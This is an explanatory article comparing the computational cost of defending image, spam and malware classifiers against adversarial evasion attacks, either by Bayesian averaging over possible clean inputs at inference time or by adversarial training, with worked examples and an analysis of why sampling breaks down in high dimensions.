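# The computational cost of making image classifiers robust to attack: inference time versus training time

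## What does it mean to protect a classifier at inference time or at training time?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the digit in a scan of handwriting or the type of a road sign. During training, developers fit the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers written θ, to examples with known labels. After deployment, the parameters stay fixed while the model labels new inputs, called queries. This stage is called inference.

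In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the model misclassifies it. The taxonomy of attacks published by NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model. Below, x is the clean input, x' is the input the model receives, and y is the true label. If there is no attack, x' equals x. The defender cannot tell from x' alone whether an attack has occurred.

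### Budgets and attacks

An attacker who could change an image without limit could swap it for another one. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, a cap ε on the distance between x and x'. For images they mostly use two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature (one number in the input, such as a pixel value). If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 0.25. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them. Both distances are rough measures of whether two images look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used L-infinity in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left fuller notions of visual similarity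 to later research.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest well-known attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes how the model's loss L, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, responds to each feature of the input, and then moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

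$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point, and brings the result back within the budget after each step. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images, the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that attackers who rely on gradients will struggle to do much better, but it doesn't rule out rare, stronger attacks that gradients fail to find. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

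In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) tested FGSM on a fairly simple, unprotected neural network that correctly labelled 99% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The attack reduced its accuracy to 62%. In their illustration, a person still sees a 2 after the attack, but the network classifies it as a 7 with high probability. The drop in accuracy depends on the network and the budget. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a different MNIST network mislabel 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

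Gallego and colleagues also attacked a classifier that sorts computer files into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs. Each file has 76 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a certain operation code, so a natural limit on the attacker is the number of features it may flip. Accuracy fell from 69% on untouched files to 53% after one flip and 42% after four.

### What "high-dimensional" means

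The comparison between the two kinds of protection depends most on the number of features, d. A colour image has three features per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, so d grows quickly with image size.

| Input | How the features add up | d |
|---|---|---|
| File in the malware data set | yes-or-no properties | 76 |
| MNIST digit | 28 × 28 grey pixels | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph (small colour images in ten classes) | 32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours | 3,072 |
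| Colour photograph at 224 by 224 | 224 × 224 pixels × 3 colours | 150,528 |

Even a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which is small for a phone camera, has almost 2,000 times as many features as the malware file.

High dimension helps the attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why using a model that computes a weighted sum of its input features. If the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the total rises by ε × m × d, where m is the average size of a weight and d is the number of features. The shift therefore grows with d even though each feature still moves by only ε. Take ε = 0.007, which on the scale of one network they attacked was the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The total moves by about 0.5m for 76 features and by more than 1,050m for 150,528 features. Weights tend to be smaller in models with more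 inputs, so the real difference is smaller than these figures suggest, but it remains. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the total mostly cancel out. Deep networks compute more than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack as a sign that such networks behave linearly enough for the argument to apply.

High dimension also makes it harder for a defender to work out what an input looked like before an attacker changed it. Understanding how a defender could attempt this requires some Bayesian statistics.

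### Averaging over what is unknown

Ordinary training produces a single best setting of θ. A Bayesian treatment keeps many settings in play and gives each a probability. The prior p(θ) holds the probabilities before any data come in. The posterior p(θ|D) holds them after the training data D, and it favours settings that explain the data well. To label an input x, the Bayesian classifier combines the answers of all the settings into the posterior predictive distribution:

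$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The integral averages the predictions of every possible parameter setting, weighted by posterior probability, rather than relying on a single setting. Suppose only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that they gave the label "2" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The predictive probability of a 2 would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65. Statisticians call this marginalising over θ. A neural network has too many possible settings for an exact sum, so in practice one draws a limited number of settings from the posterior and averages their predictions.

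A defender can marginalise over the clean input x as well as the parameters, since x is also unknown under attack. To do this, the defender averages the classifier's predictions over the clean inputs that could have produced the received input x', weighting each by its probability. These weights depend on assumptions about how the attacker behaves.

### From a known opponent to an uncertain one

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first systematic attempt to build a model of the attacker into a classifier. It treats the two as players in a game, with spam as the motivating example. The attacker gains utility when a malicious message passes as innocent and loses some for every feature it changes, so a spammer has no reason to change an advertisement so much that it stops selling the product. The classifier has its own gains and losses, and each side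 looks for its best strategy against the other.

A game theorist would normally look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that this is intractable in general, because a strategy for the defender is a whole classifier, and the number of possible classifiers is doubly exponential in the number of features. Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible inputs, and there are more than four billion ways to assign one of two labels to each input. They settled for a single exchange of moves, in which the defender trains as if the data were clean, the adversary finds the best attack on that classifier, and the defender finds the best reply to that attack.

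Even this shorter game requires a strong assumption, called common knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that "all parameters of both players are known to each other". They admitted that this is unlikely in practice, but hoped that each side could make a rough guess about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, made the same criticism of the whole field, because attackers of security systems work hard to hide their goals and knowledge.

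Adversarial risk analysis does not assume common knowledge. It advises only the defender and treats the attacker's choice as random. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, applied it to the problem that Dalvi's group had posed. The defender does not know what the attacker would gain from a given mistake, or how likely the attacker thinks that mistake is, so the defender puts a probability distribution on both. A computer then draws a possible attacker from those distributions, works out that attacker's best attack, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which the attacker changes a clean input x into x' estimates the attack model p(x'|x), the probability the defender assigns to that change. With common knowledge, every draw would give the same attack, so the probabilities would all be 0 or 1.

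However, a realistic model of the attacker can still be too optimistic, because a distribution over attackers covers only those the defender thought of. NIST describes many defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then fell to stronger ones. It wants researchers to test new defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. FGSM and PGD in their usual form likewise assume an attacker who can read the model's parameters. Most criminals probably can't. In one study cited by NIST, of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, the real attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. The assumption is still reasonable for testing, because a defence that survives a fully informed attacker should survive an ignorant one. A defender can therefore design against an uncertain attacker and test against an informed one. Gallego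 and colleagues went some way towards this in their malware experiment, where the simulated attacker knew the classifier's true probabilities.

### Two places to do the work

The attack model p(x'|x) gives the probability that a clean input x becomes an attacked input x'. A deployed classifier needs the reverse, the origin distribution p(x|x'), which gives the probability that the observed input x' came from a clean input x. Protection at inference time and protection at training time differ largely in which of these distributions is sampled, and when.

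With inference-time protection, the defender trains the classifier on clean data in the usual way. When an input x' arrives, the system draws several candidate clean inputs from p(x|x'), classifies each one and averages the results. All the extra computation happens at inference time and is repeated for every query.

To protect a classifier at training time, the defender simulates attacks from p(x'|x) while fitting the model, so that the learned parameters already account for them. The deployed model then classifies the attacked input x' directly. The best-known example is adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to fool that same model.

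In *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, the journal version of the 2020 paper, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024) present an inference-time procedure, "usable during operations", and a training-time procedure for large-scale problems, "implementable during the training stage". They have two because, as they wrote in the earlier version, sampling origins was workable for 76 binary features but "clearly not feasible computationally" for images.

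Many papers call the two kinds of protection reactive and proactive, but the words do not always fall in the same place. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) the proactive defence changes the training objective and the reactive one works on inputs as they arrive. Rios Insua and colleagues use "reactive" for such things as detecting attacks and retraining often, and list the method of Naveiro's group as proactive because it plans for an attacker, although its extra computation happens query by query. Sorting defences by when the computation happens avoids the muddle, and it leads straight to a way of comparing their costs:

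total cost = training cost + number of queries × cost per query

Training-time protection adds to the computation needed for training, and inference-time protection adds to the computation needed for each query. Both can be measured in processor time, energy or money. Suppose, for illustration, that robust training adds ten hours of processor time and that averaging over origins adds a tenth of a second to each query. The two totals are equal at 360,000 queries. A hospital that classifies a few thousand scans a year might never reach that number, while a busy photo service would pass it within a day. The comparison assumes that the classifier is trained only once. If attackers change their methods and the defender has to retrain, the ten hours must be spent again, whereas a system that averages at inference time can adopt a new attack model without changing θ.

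Response time and memory need to be measured separately from total computation, because either can rule out a method even when the total is small. Running a hundred candidate origins through a hundred processors at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. An overnight malware scan can process them one by one, but a car that has to recognise a road sign can't wait that long. Memory matters because a Bayesian classifier that stores twenty draws from the posterior stores twenty full sets of parameters. An inference-time method may also have to keep training examples available to judge which clean inputs are plausible.

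A classifier protected at training time can still need extra computation at inference time. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* reports that its proactive defence moderately increases training time and adds no overhead at test time "beyond standard Bayesian inference". It recommends that defence where answers must come fast or inputs have many features, and considers the reactive one viable for inputs with few. However, with twenty posterior draws, standard Bayesian inference already takes twenty evaluations of the network per query, before any defence is added. Averaging over a hundred candidate origins as well raises the number to 2,000.

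## How does a classifier average over possible attacks when an input arrives?

An unprotected classifier treats the input it receives, x', as if it were the clean input x. This makes spam filters much less accurate under attack. Naveiro's lecture slides on adversarial classification report results for filters trained on Spambase, a public collection of emails with yes-or-no features. The attacker inserts "good words", which are common in honest mail, into spam. The accuracy of naive Bayes, a filter that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, fell from 89.1% to 77.4%. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, fell further, from 92.8% to 68.1%.

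Protection at inference time keeps the trained probabilities p(y|x) of such a filter and changes only the inputs at which the system evaluates them.

### The decision rule

Some mistakes cost more than others, so the rule starts from a utility u(ŷ, y), the value to the defender of answering ŷ when the true label is y. On a clean input, the classifier picks the label with the highest expected utility:

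$$\hat y^*(x) = \arg\max_{\hat y} \sum_y u(\hat y, y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the most probable label. The rest of the argument is the same whether the probabilities come from a single fitted setting of θ or from an average over the posterior.

Under attack the classifier has x' and needs p(y|x'). The law of total probability splits this over the possible clean inputs:

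$$p(y \mid x') = \int p(y \mid x, x')\, p(x \mid x')\, dx$$

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020), Gallego and colleagues replace p(y|x, x') with p(y|x). They assume, in other words, that someone who knew the clean input would learn nothing more about the label from seeing what the attacker made of it. The assumption can fail, but it makes the problem much easier, because p(y|x) is exactly what the classifier learned from clean data. The decision becomes

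$$\hat y^*(x') = \arg\max_{\hat y} \sum_y u(\hat y, y) \int p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid x')\, dx$$

The integral usually has no formula, so the system draws N clean inputs x₁, …, x_N from the origin distribution p(x|x') and averages the classifier's answers:

$$p(y \mid x') \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x_n)$$

Suppose a spam filter receives a message that is equally likely to be unaltered or to be an advertisement to which someone added friendly words. If the message is unaltered, the filter gives it a 0.2 probability of being spam. If it was altered, the filter would have given the original a probability of 0.9. The average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. An unprotected filter uses only the 0.2 and delivers the message, whereas a filter that averages blocks it if both kinds of error are equally bad. If blocking an honest message does twice the harm of delivering spam, the filter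 should block only when the probability of spam exceeds two thirds, so it should deliver this message.

The result also depends on how probable each history is. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the defender blocks the message only if the probability that it is an altered advertisement is above 3/7, or about 0.43. At 0.3, the average would be 0.41 and the message would get through. Two defenders with the same classifier but different views of the attacker can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same message.

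Sampling adds its own error. With 100 draws in this example, the estimate exceeds 0.5 only if at least 43 are the altered advertisement. About one time in fifteen, chance produces fewer than 43, and the filter delivers a message it should have blocked. With 1,000 draws, this error happens about three times in a million. Messages whose true average is further from the threshold need far fewer draws.

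### Where the origin probabilities come from

Gallego and colleagues describe the ability to sample from the origin distribution as a key ingredient of their framework. Bayes' rule gives that distribution in terms of the attack model and the frequency of clean inputs:

$$p(x \mid x') = \frac{p(x' \mid x)\, p(x)}{\int p(x' \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz}$$

A clean input is a likely origin of x' if it is common and attackers often turn it into x'. In the spam example, the odds could be equal because one email in 10,000 is the friendly message, which nobody alters, and two in 10,000 are the advertisement, half of which attackers turn into x'. Each origin then accounts for one email in 10,000.

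When the attacker has few options, the system can list every possible origin and needs no sampling. Rios Insua and colleagues use a spam example in which the attacker may insert at most two good words. Since the attacker only adds words, the origin of x' must be x' itself or x' with one or two of its good words removed. If x' contains ten good words, it has 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 possible origins, and the filter can weigh all of them exactly.

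An alternative that needs less computation is to ignore the attacker's motives and treat inputs close to x' as more likely origins than distant ones. This distance-only heuristic needs no attack model, but it spreads the weight over so many candidates that the true origin gets very little. In the malware data, which have 76 yes-or-no features, every file has 76 neighbours that differ from it in one feature. If an attacker flipped one feature, exactly one of those neighbours is the origin. With equal weights on x' and all its neighbours, the true origin gets 1/77 of the weight, about 1.3%. If the classifier considers the true origin 90% likely to be malicious and every other candidate 20%, the average is 20.9%, barely above the 20% it would give x' without protection.

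An attack model puts most of the weight on a few neighbours, because most of the 76 are files that nobody would write or malicious files whose authors would have made a different change.

### Simulating the attacker

The defender can already simulate attackers through adversarial risk analysis. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) turns those simulations into a sample of origins and needs no formula for p(x'|x). The version in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* works as follows for a received file x':

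1. Draw a candidate clean file x from the distribution of clean files, for instance by picking one at random from the clean training data.
2. Draw a label y for it from the trained classifier's probabilities p(y|x).
3. If y is an innocent label, leave the file unchanged. If y is a malicious label, draw an attacker, which means drawing a set of utilities and a set of beliefs about how the classifier would label each altered version of the file.
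4. Find the version of the file that gives this attacker the highest expected utility. Call the result x̃'.
5. Compare x̃' with the file x' that actually arrived. If the distance between them is no larger than a tolerance δ, keep x. Otherwise discard it.
6. Start again, and stop when N clean files have survived.

The fourth step is a small optimisation problem. Let A(x) be the set of files within the attacker's reach, including x itself. The attacker picks

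$$\tilde x' = \arg\max_{z \in A(x)} \sum_{\hat y} U(\hat y, y, z)\, P(\hat y \mid z)$$

where U is the attacker's utility, including the cost of making changes, and P is the attacker's own estimate of the classifier's response. If the attacker may flip one feature out of 76, A(x) contains 77 files, and a computer can try them all.

The table shows three invented attackers who start from the same virus. Each can leave it unchanged, flip feature A or flip feature B. A flip subtracts 0.1 from the attacker's payoff, and getting past the classifier adds the amount in the second column.

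| Attacker | Value of getting through | Believed chance: unchanged, A, B | Expected gain: unchanged, A, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | flip A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.15, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.12, 0.26, 0.42 | flip B |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.10, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.00 | leave alone |

The second attacker has different beliefs about the classifier from the first, so it attacks a different feature. The third doesn't attack because it would gain too little. The choices of thousands of such attackers would give an estimate of p(x'|x, y), the attack model for a file with a known label, but the ABC sampler doesn't need that estimate. It draws one attacker for each malicious candidate and checks the result.

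The check in the fifth step turns simulated attacks into a sample of possible original files. Before this check, the sampler generates each pair of files x and x̃' with probability p(x) × p(x̃'|x). If it keeps only pairs in which x̃' equals x' exactly, it keeps each x in proportion to p(x) × p(x'|x), the numerator of Bayes' rule. The x files it keeps are therefore exact draws from p(x|x').

Exact matching discards most of the simulated files, though. The average number of simulations per surviving file is 1 divided by the probability of receiving x'. If one file in 50,000 matches x' exactly, a sample of 100 origins takes about five million simulated files. There are 2⁷⁶, or about 7.6 × 10²², combinations of 76 yes-or-no features, and many real files will be much rarer than one in 50,000.

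With a tolerance above zero, the sampler also accepts near misses, so it discards fewer simulations. This reduces accuracy, because some of the accepted files could never have become x'. Summary statistics reduce the work further. The sampler computes a few numbers from each file, such as how many of its features concern network access, and compares these numbers for x̃' and x' instead of comparing the files themselves.

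Statisticians call summaries sufficient if they retain everything in x' that bears on its origin. Using sufficient summaries loses nothing, but in practice one rarely finds a short set of them. With other summaries, the sampler draws origins for all files that have similar summaries. If the attacker changed a feature that none of the summaries reflects, the sampler can't distinguish the attacked file from its original and will keep candidates of both kinds.

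### The malware experiment

Gallego and colleagues tested the sampler on the malware data with attacks that change one feature. They used 12 summary statistics and, in the final comparison, a tolerance of 1.

| Files and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean files, no protection | 0.68 |
| Attacked files, no protection | 0.52 |
| Attacked files, averaging with the distance-only heuristic | 0.52 |
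| Attacked files, averaging with simulated attackers | 0.66 |

The attack lowered the unprotected classifier's performance by 16 percentage points, and the full method recovered 14 of them. In a separate comparison on the same data, the unprotected figures were 0.69 and 0.53. The distance-only method also averages over possible origins, yet it does no better than no protection. The improvement must therefore come from the model of the attacker, which determines the origins that go into the average.

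This makes 0.66 a somewhat favourable figure. The attacks in the test came from a simulated attacker who maximises expected utility, which is the kind of attacker the defender's model assumes. A real malware author who behaved differently, or who could change six features instead of one, might produce files whose original versions the sampler rarely proposes. The experiment supports the method when the defender's model of the attacker is roughly right and the problem is small enough for rejection sampling to work.

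The tolerance may also be too wide. If the summaries are individual features or counts of features, flipping one feature changes a summary by about 1, so a tolerance of 1 is as large as the change the attack makes. The sampler would then accept many files that merely resemble x'. Judging by the accuracy, this seems to have done little harm here.

### Weighting stored examples

The ABC sampler discards most of its candidates. An alternative is to keep every candidate and weight it using the attack model. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, by Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, does this with the training data. It treats the N stored training inputs x₁, …, x_N as the possible origins of x' and weights each by the probability that an attacker would turn it into x'.

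Here the attack model is p(x'|x, θ), because an attacker who can read the classifier's parameters will adapt the attack to them. The defender doesn't know the parameters exactly either, and holds S draws θ₁, …, θ_S from the posterior. For each draw θ_s, the offline estimator computes a weighted average over the stored inputs, written q_s(y) below. It then takes a plain average over the draws:

$$w_{si} = \frac{p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)}{\sum_{k} p(x' \mid x_k, \theta_s)}, \qquad q_s(y) = \sum_{i} w_{si}\, p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s), \qquad p(y \mid x', D) \approx \frac{q_1(y) + \dots + q_S(y)}{S}$$

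For the simplest attack in the paper, the probability p(x'|x, θ) has a formula. The attacker takes one step up the gradient of the loss and adds Gaussian noise, so the attacked inputs scatter around a single predictable point. The system attacks each stored image and gives that image a high weight if the result is close to x'. An image of a 2 can therefore get a high weight for an x' that looks more like a 7, if attacking that 2 would have produced something similar.

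The offline estimator relies on an approximation. It assumes that x' contains negligible information about θ, so that the posterior from training can stay fixed. However, if attackers tailor their attacks to the parameters, an attacked input is a clue to the parameters. The online estimator takes this clue into account by putting all the weights over a common denominator:

$$p(y \mid x', D) \approx \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s)\, p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{k=1}^{N} p(x' \mid x_k, \theta_s)}$$

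A small invented case, with two stored inputs and two posterior draws, makes the difference visible.

| Draw | Probability that x₁ and x₂ become x' | Sum | Probability of "bad" for x₁ and x₂ | Weighted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3 |
| θ₂ | 0.06, 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.8 |

The offline estimator weights the two predictions equally and returns 0.55. But the stored inputs are four times as likely to produce x' under θ₂ as under θ₁, so the online estimator gives θ₂ four times the weight and returns 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. In effect, it updates the posterior on every query. If the attack model doesn't depend on θ, the sums are equal for every draw and the two estimators agree. The online estimator is biased when S and N are finite, but the bias disappears as both grow.

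Arce and colleagues compared the offline and online estimators on MNIST digits, using 50 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 2. An unprotected Bayesian network fell from 96% accuracy on clean digits to 6% on attacked ones. With the offline estimator, accuracy was 87% on clean digits and 77% under attack. The online estimator did slightly better, with 89% and 81%. Both prevent most of the damage from the attack, but they lower accuracy on clean digits by seven to nine points. A deployed system can't avoid this loss, since it can't tell which inputs are clean.

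The probabilities behind those labels are much less reliable. The paper measures them by negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving the true label a low probability, so lower is better. On clean digits, the unprotected network scored 0.12, the online estimator 3.46 and the offline one 10.18. Arce and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to oversmoothing, in which averaging blurs the prediction across labels. But a completely blurred prediction, which gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, would score 2.3, so blurring alone can hardly explain a score of 10. Some of the errors must be very confident. This matters because the decision rule needs usable probabilities whenever some mistakes are worse than others.

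Both estimators must keep the training data in memory, so the experiments that measured running time used a random subset of 100 training inputs, with five posterior draws. Each query still requires 500 weights. A new image is never identical to a stored one, so the estimators always average over stored images that resemble the true original. Many realistic attacks, such as those that optimise over many steps, have no formula for p(x'|x, θ). The defender can simulate these attacks but can't compute the weights, and so must return to methods such as ABC, which scale poorly as the number of features grows.

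### What the attacked input reveals about the label

Both methods assume that x' adds nothing about the label once x is known. Yet the ABC sampler contains a reason to doubt this, since it lets only malicious files change. If x' differs from x, someone altered the file, and if only malicious files have attackers behind them, the file must be malicious. Bayes' rule shows what the assumption leaves out:

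$$p(y \mid x, x') = \frac{p(x' \mid x, y)\, p(y \mid x)}{p(x' \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side equals p(y|x) only if p(x'|x, y) is the same for every label that x could have.

In the spam example, the advertisement had a 0.9 probability of being spam before anyone altered it. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that a message that looks like this is honest. If nobody disguises honest messages, an altered advertisement is certainly spam, and the correct average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60 instead of 0.55. The decision stays the same, and the error is small because 0.9 was already close to 1.

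The error grows when the original email was ambiguous. Suppose ten in every 10,000 emails are of a kind that has a 0.3 probability of being spam, and spammers always turn the three that are spam into x'. Another three look like x' from the start, have a 0.2 probability of being spam, and stay unchanged. Half the arrivals of x' therefore come from each group. The decision rule averages 0.2 and 0.3, gets 0.25 and delivers the message. But every altered message is spam, so the true probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60, and the filter should have blocked it.

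A smaller error occurs in the opposite direction, because a message that attackers could have altered but didn't is a little less likely to be spam. If 20% of the messages that look a certain way are spam, and attackers disguise half of that spam, the share of spam among the messages that arrive unchanged is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

An older method, from a 2018 paper on adversarial risk analysis by Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, avoids both errors. They also let only malicious items change, but they compute p(x'|y), the probability of receiving x' given each label. For an innocent item, this is the frequency of x' among clean innocent items. For a malicious item, they multiply the frequency of each possible original by the probability that an attacker would turn it into x', then add up the results. In the example with ambiguous originals, 3.6 emails in 10,000 are spam that arrives as x'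 and 2.4 are honest mail that arrives as x', which gives the correct probability of spam, 0.60. Their method requires a generative classifier, which models how often each input occurs under each label. Such a model is harder to learn than p(y|x) when inputs have many features, and many standard classifiers, including ordinary neural networks, don't provide one.

A defender who already runs the ABC sampler can avoid the questionable assumption more easily by counting labels. The second step draws a label for every candidate, and the attack simulation depends on that label, so the surviving pairs are draws of x and y together, given x'. The fraction of surviving pairs with label y estimates p(y|x') directly, although any error from the tolerance and the summaries remains. Counting is somewhat noisier than averaging probabilities. With 100 surviving pairs and a true value near 0.55, the typical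 error is about 0.05, compared with 0.035 for the average in the original spam example.

The decision rule is exact in two situations. One is when the attack doesn't depend on the label once x is fixed, as with random corruption or an attacker who alters honest and malicious items alike. The other is when the clean input determines the label, so p(y|x) is 0 or 1 and x' adds no information. Handwritten digits come close to this second case, because a clean image almost always makes the digit clear. In the MNIST experiment, Arce and colleagues' simulated attacks use the true label to decide which way to push the image, while their attack model p(x'|x, θ) omits it, but this mismatch should matter little when the image nearly determines the label. Malware may not meet the condition as well, since the classifier was right about only 68% of clean files. If the 76 yes-or-no features can't determine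 what a file does, evidence that someone altered it is useful for classifying it.

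## Why does that averaging become intractable for images?

Averaging takes little compute once a system has N independent draws from the origin distribution p(x|x'). Each draw contributes a probability between 0 and 1, which has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the typical error of the average is at most 0.5/√N. This bound does not depend on the number of features, d, so a hundred draws keep the typical error to at most 0.05 for a photograph as well as for a malware file. The malware experiment in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* is consistent with this. With five sampled origins per file, the protected classifier already beat the unprotected one on attacked files, and its accuracy soon levelled off as the number of draws grew.

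The draws are hard to obtain. A computer can easily run an attack on a clean image, but no general program can run the attack backwards, from the altered image to the originals that might have led to it. The ABC sampler and the weighted estimators therefore propose clean images and check how well each one accounts for x'. As d grows, almost every proposal fails.

### Few simulated attacks match the input

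The sampler that keeps a clean input only if its simulated attack reproduces x' exactly needs far more simulations for images than for malware files. As an illustration, suppose that a simulated attack agrees with x' on each feature with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All 76 features of a malware file then agree with probability 0.9⁷⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the sampler keeps about one clean input per 3,000 simulations. For 784 black-or-white pixels, the probability is about 10⁻³⁶. A computer that simulated a billion attacks per second would need more than a billion times the age of the universe to find one clean input to keep.

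Tolerating some mismatched pixels helps only if the tolerance grows with the size of the image. In the same illustration, the average simulated attack disagrees with x' on 78 of the 784 pixels. If the sampler accepts up to 40 disagreements, about one simulation in two million passes. If it accepts up to 78, about half pass, but the sampler then barely filters, and most of the simulations it keeps bear little relation to x'.

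For continuous features such as brightness, a standard calculation gives the rate at which ABC converges. Let n be the number of simulations and q the number of quantities the sampler compares. A simulation lands within a small distance δ of x' with probability proportional to δ^q, the volume of a ball in q dimensions. About nδ^q candidates survive, up to a constant, so the variance of their average is proportional to 1/(nδ^q). The near misses also cause a bias, which is proportional to δ² if the distributions are smooth. Shrinking δ reduces the bias but raises the variance, and the best compromise makes the squared bias about as large as the variance. This gives

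$$\delta \propto n^{-1/(q+4)}, \qquad \text{typical error} \propto n^{-2/(q+4)}$$

When q = 0, the error falls as 1/√n, the ordinary Monte Carlo rate. To halve the error, the defender must multiply the number of simulations by 2^((q + 4)/2). This factor is 4 when q = 0, 256 when q = 12, about 10¹² when q = 76 and about 4 × 10¹¹⁸ when q = 784.

Summary statistics reduce this problem by making q small. Gallego and colleagues compared only 12 of the 76 malware features, choosing those with the largest coefficients in the classifier. If each feature agrees with probability 0.9, all 12 agree 28% of the time. But the sampler ignores the other 64 features, which introduces a bias that no number of simulations can remove. The bias was probably small here because an attacker who wants to change the classifier's answer will tend to alter features with large coefficients, which the summaries keep.

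Images offer no such shortlist. An L-infinity attack changes every pixel slightly but barely changes simple summaries of the image. If an attacker raises or lowers each of 784 pixels by 0.25 in a random-looking pattern, the average brightness typically moves by 0.25/√784, or about 0.009. A sampler that compared images by average brightness would therefore accept originals of every digit. Computing summaries that could still separate a 2 from a 7 after an attack would involve much of the same work as classifying the image, and an attacker could target those summaries too.

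### One candidate takes nearly all the weight

The weighted estimators, which keep every candidate, are a form of importance sampling. They draw candidates from a distribution that is easy to sample from, the distribution of clean images p(x), and weight them to represent a harder one, p(x|x'). The weight of a candidate x is proportional to p(x'|x).

If the features contribute independently, the logarithm of a weight is a sum of d terms, so its spread across candidates grows like √d. The weights are exponentials of these sums, so modest differences between sums become large ratios between weights. For example, if each term has a standard deviation of 1, the log weight has a standard deviation of √d, and two candidates that far apart differ in weight by a factor of e^√d. This is about 28 for 11 features, 6,000 for 76 and 10¹² for 784. The best candidate in the sample therefore gets nearly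 all the weight, even if it is a poor match for x'.

Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, studied this collapse because it ruins a method for combining weather forecasts with new observations. In their simulations, the largest weight still moved towards 1 even though they increased the number of candidates with the dimension, from 316 in 10 dimensions to 17,676 in 50 and 100,000 in 100. They argued that for Gaussian models of the kind they simulated, collapse follows unless the number of candidates grows exponentially with d. For a broader class of models, they could prove only a weaker threshold, exponential in the cube root of d. Heavy-tailed noise, under which a large mismatch reduces a candidate's weight less, slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

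Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many candidates are enough. Their answer depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For the origins of x' it is

$$L = \int p(x \mid x')\, \log \frac{p(x \mid x')}{p(x)}\, dx$$

L is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if x' gives no information about its origin, and it grows as x' narrows down the possible origins. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a sample of about e^L candidates is necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the log ratio inside the integral stays close to its average for most true origins. The change from failure to success is sharp on a logarithmic scale. The main term in their error bound shrinks like e^(−t/4) with e^(L+t) candidates, whereas with e^(L−t) candidates the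 estimate fails for some questions with a probability that approaches 1 as t grows.

Suppose each feature contributes 0.05 nats. A yes-or-no feature that is present in half of all clean inputs contributes this much if x' raises its probability from 50% to about 66%. If the features are independent, L = 0.05d. The defender then needs about 2 candidates for 11 features, 45 for 76 features and 10¹⁷ for 784 features.

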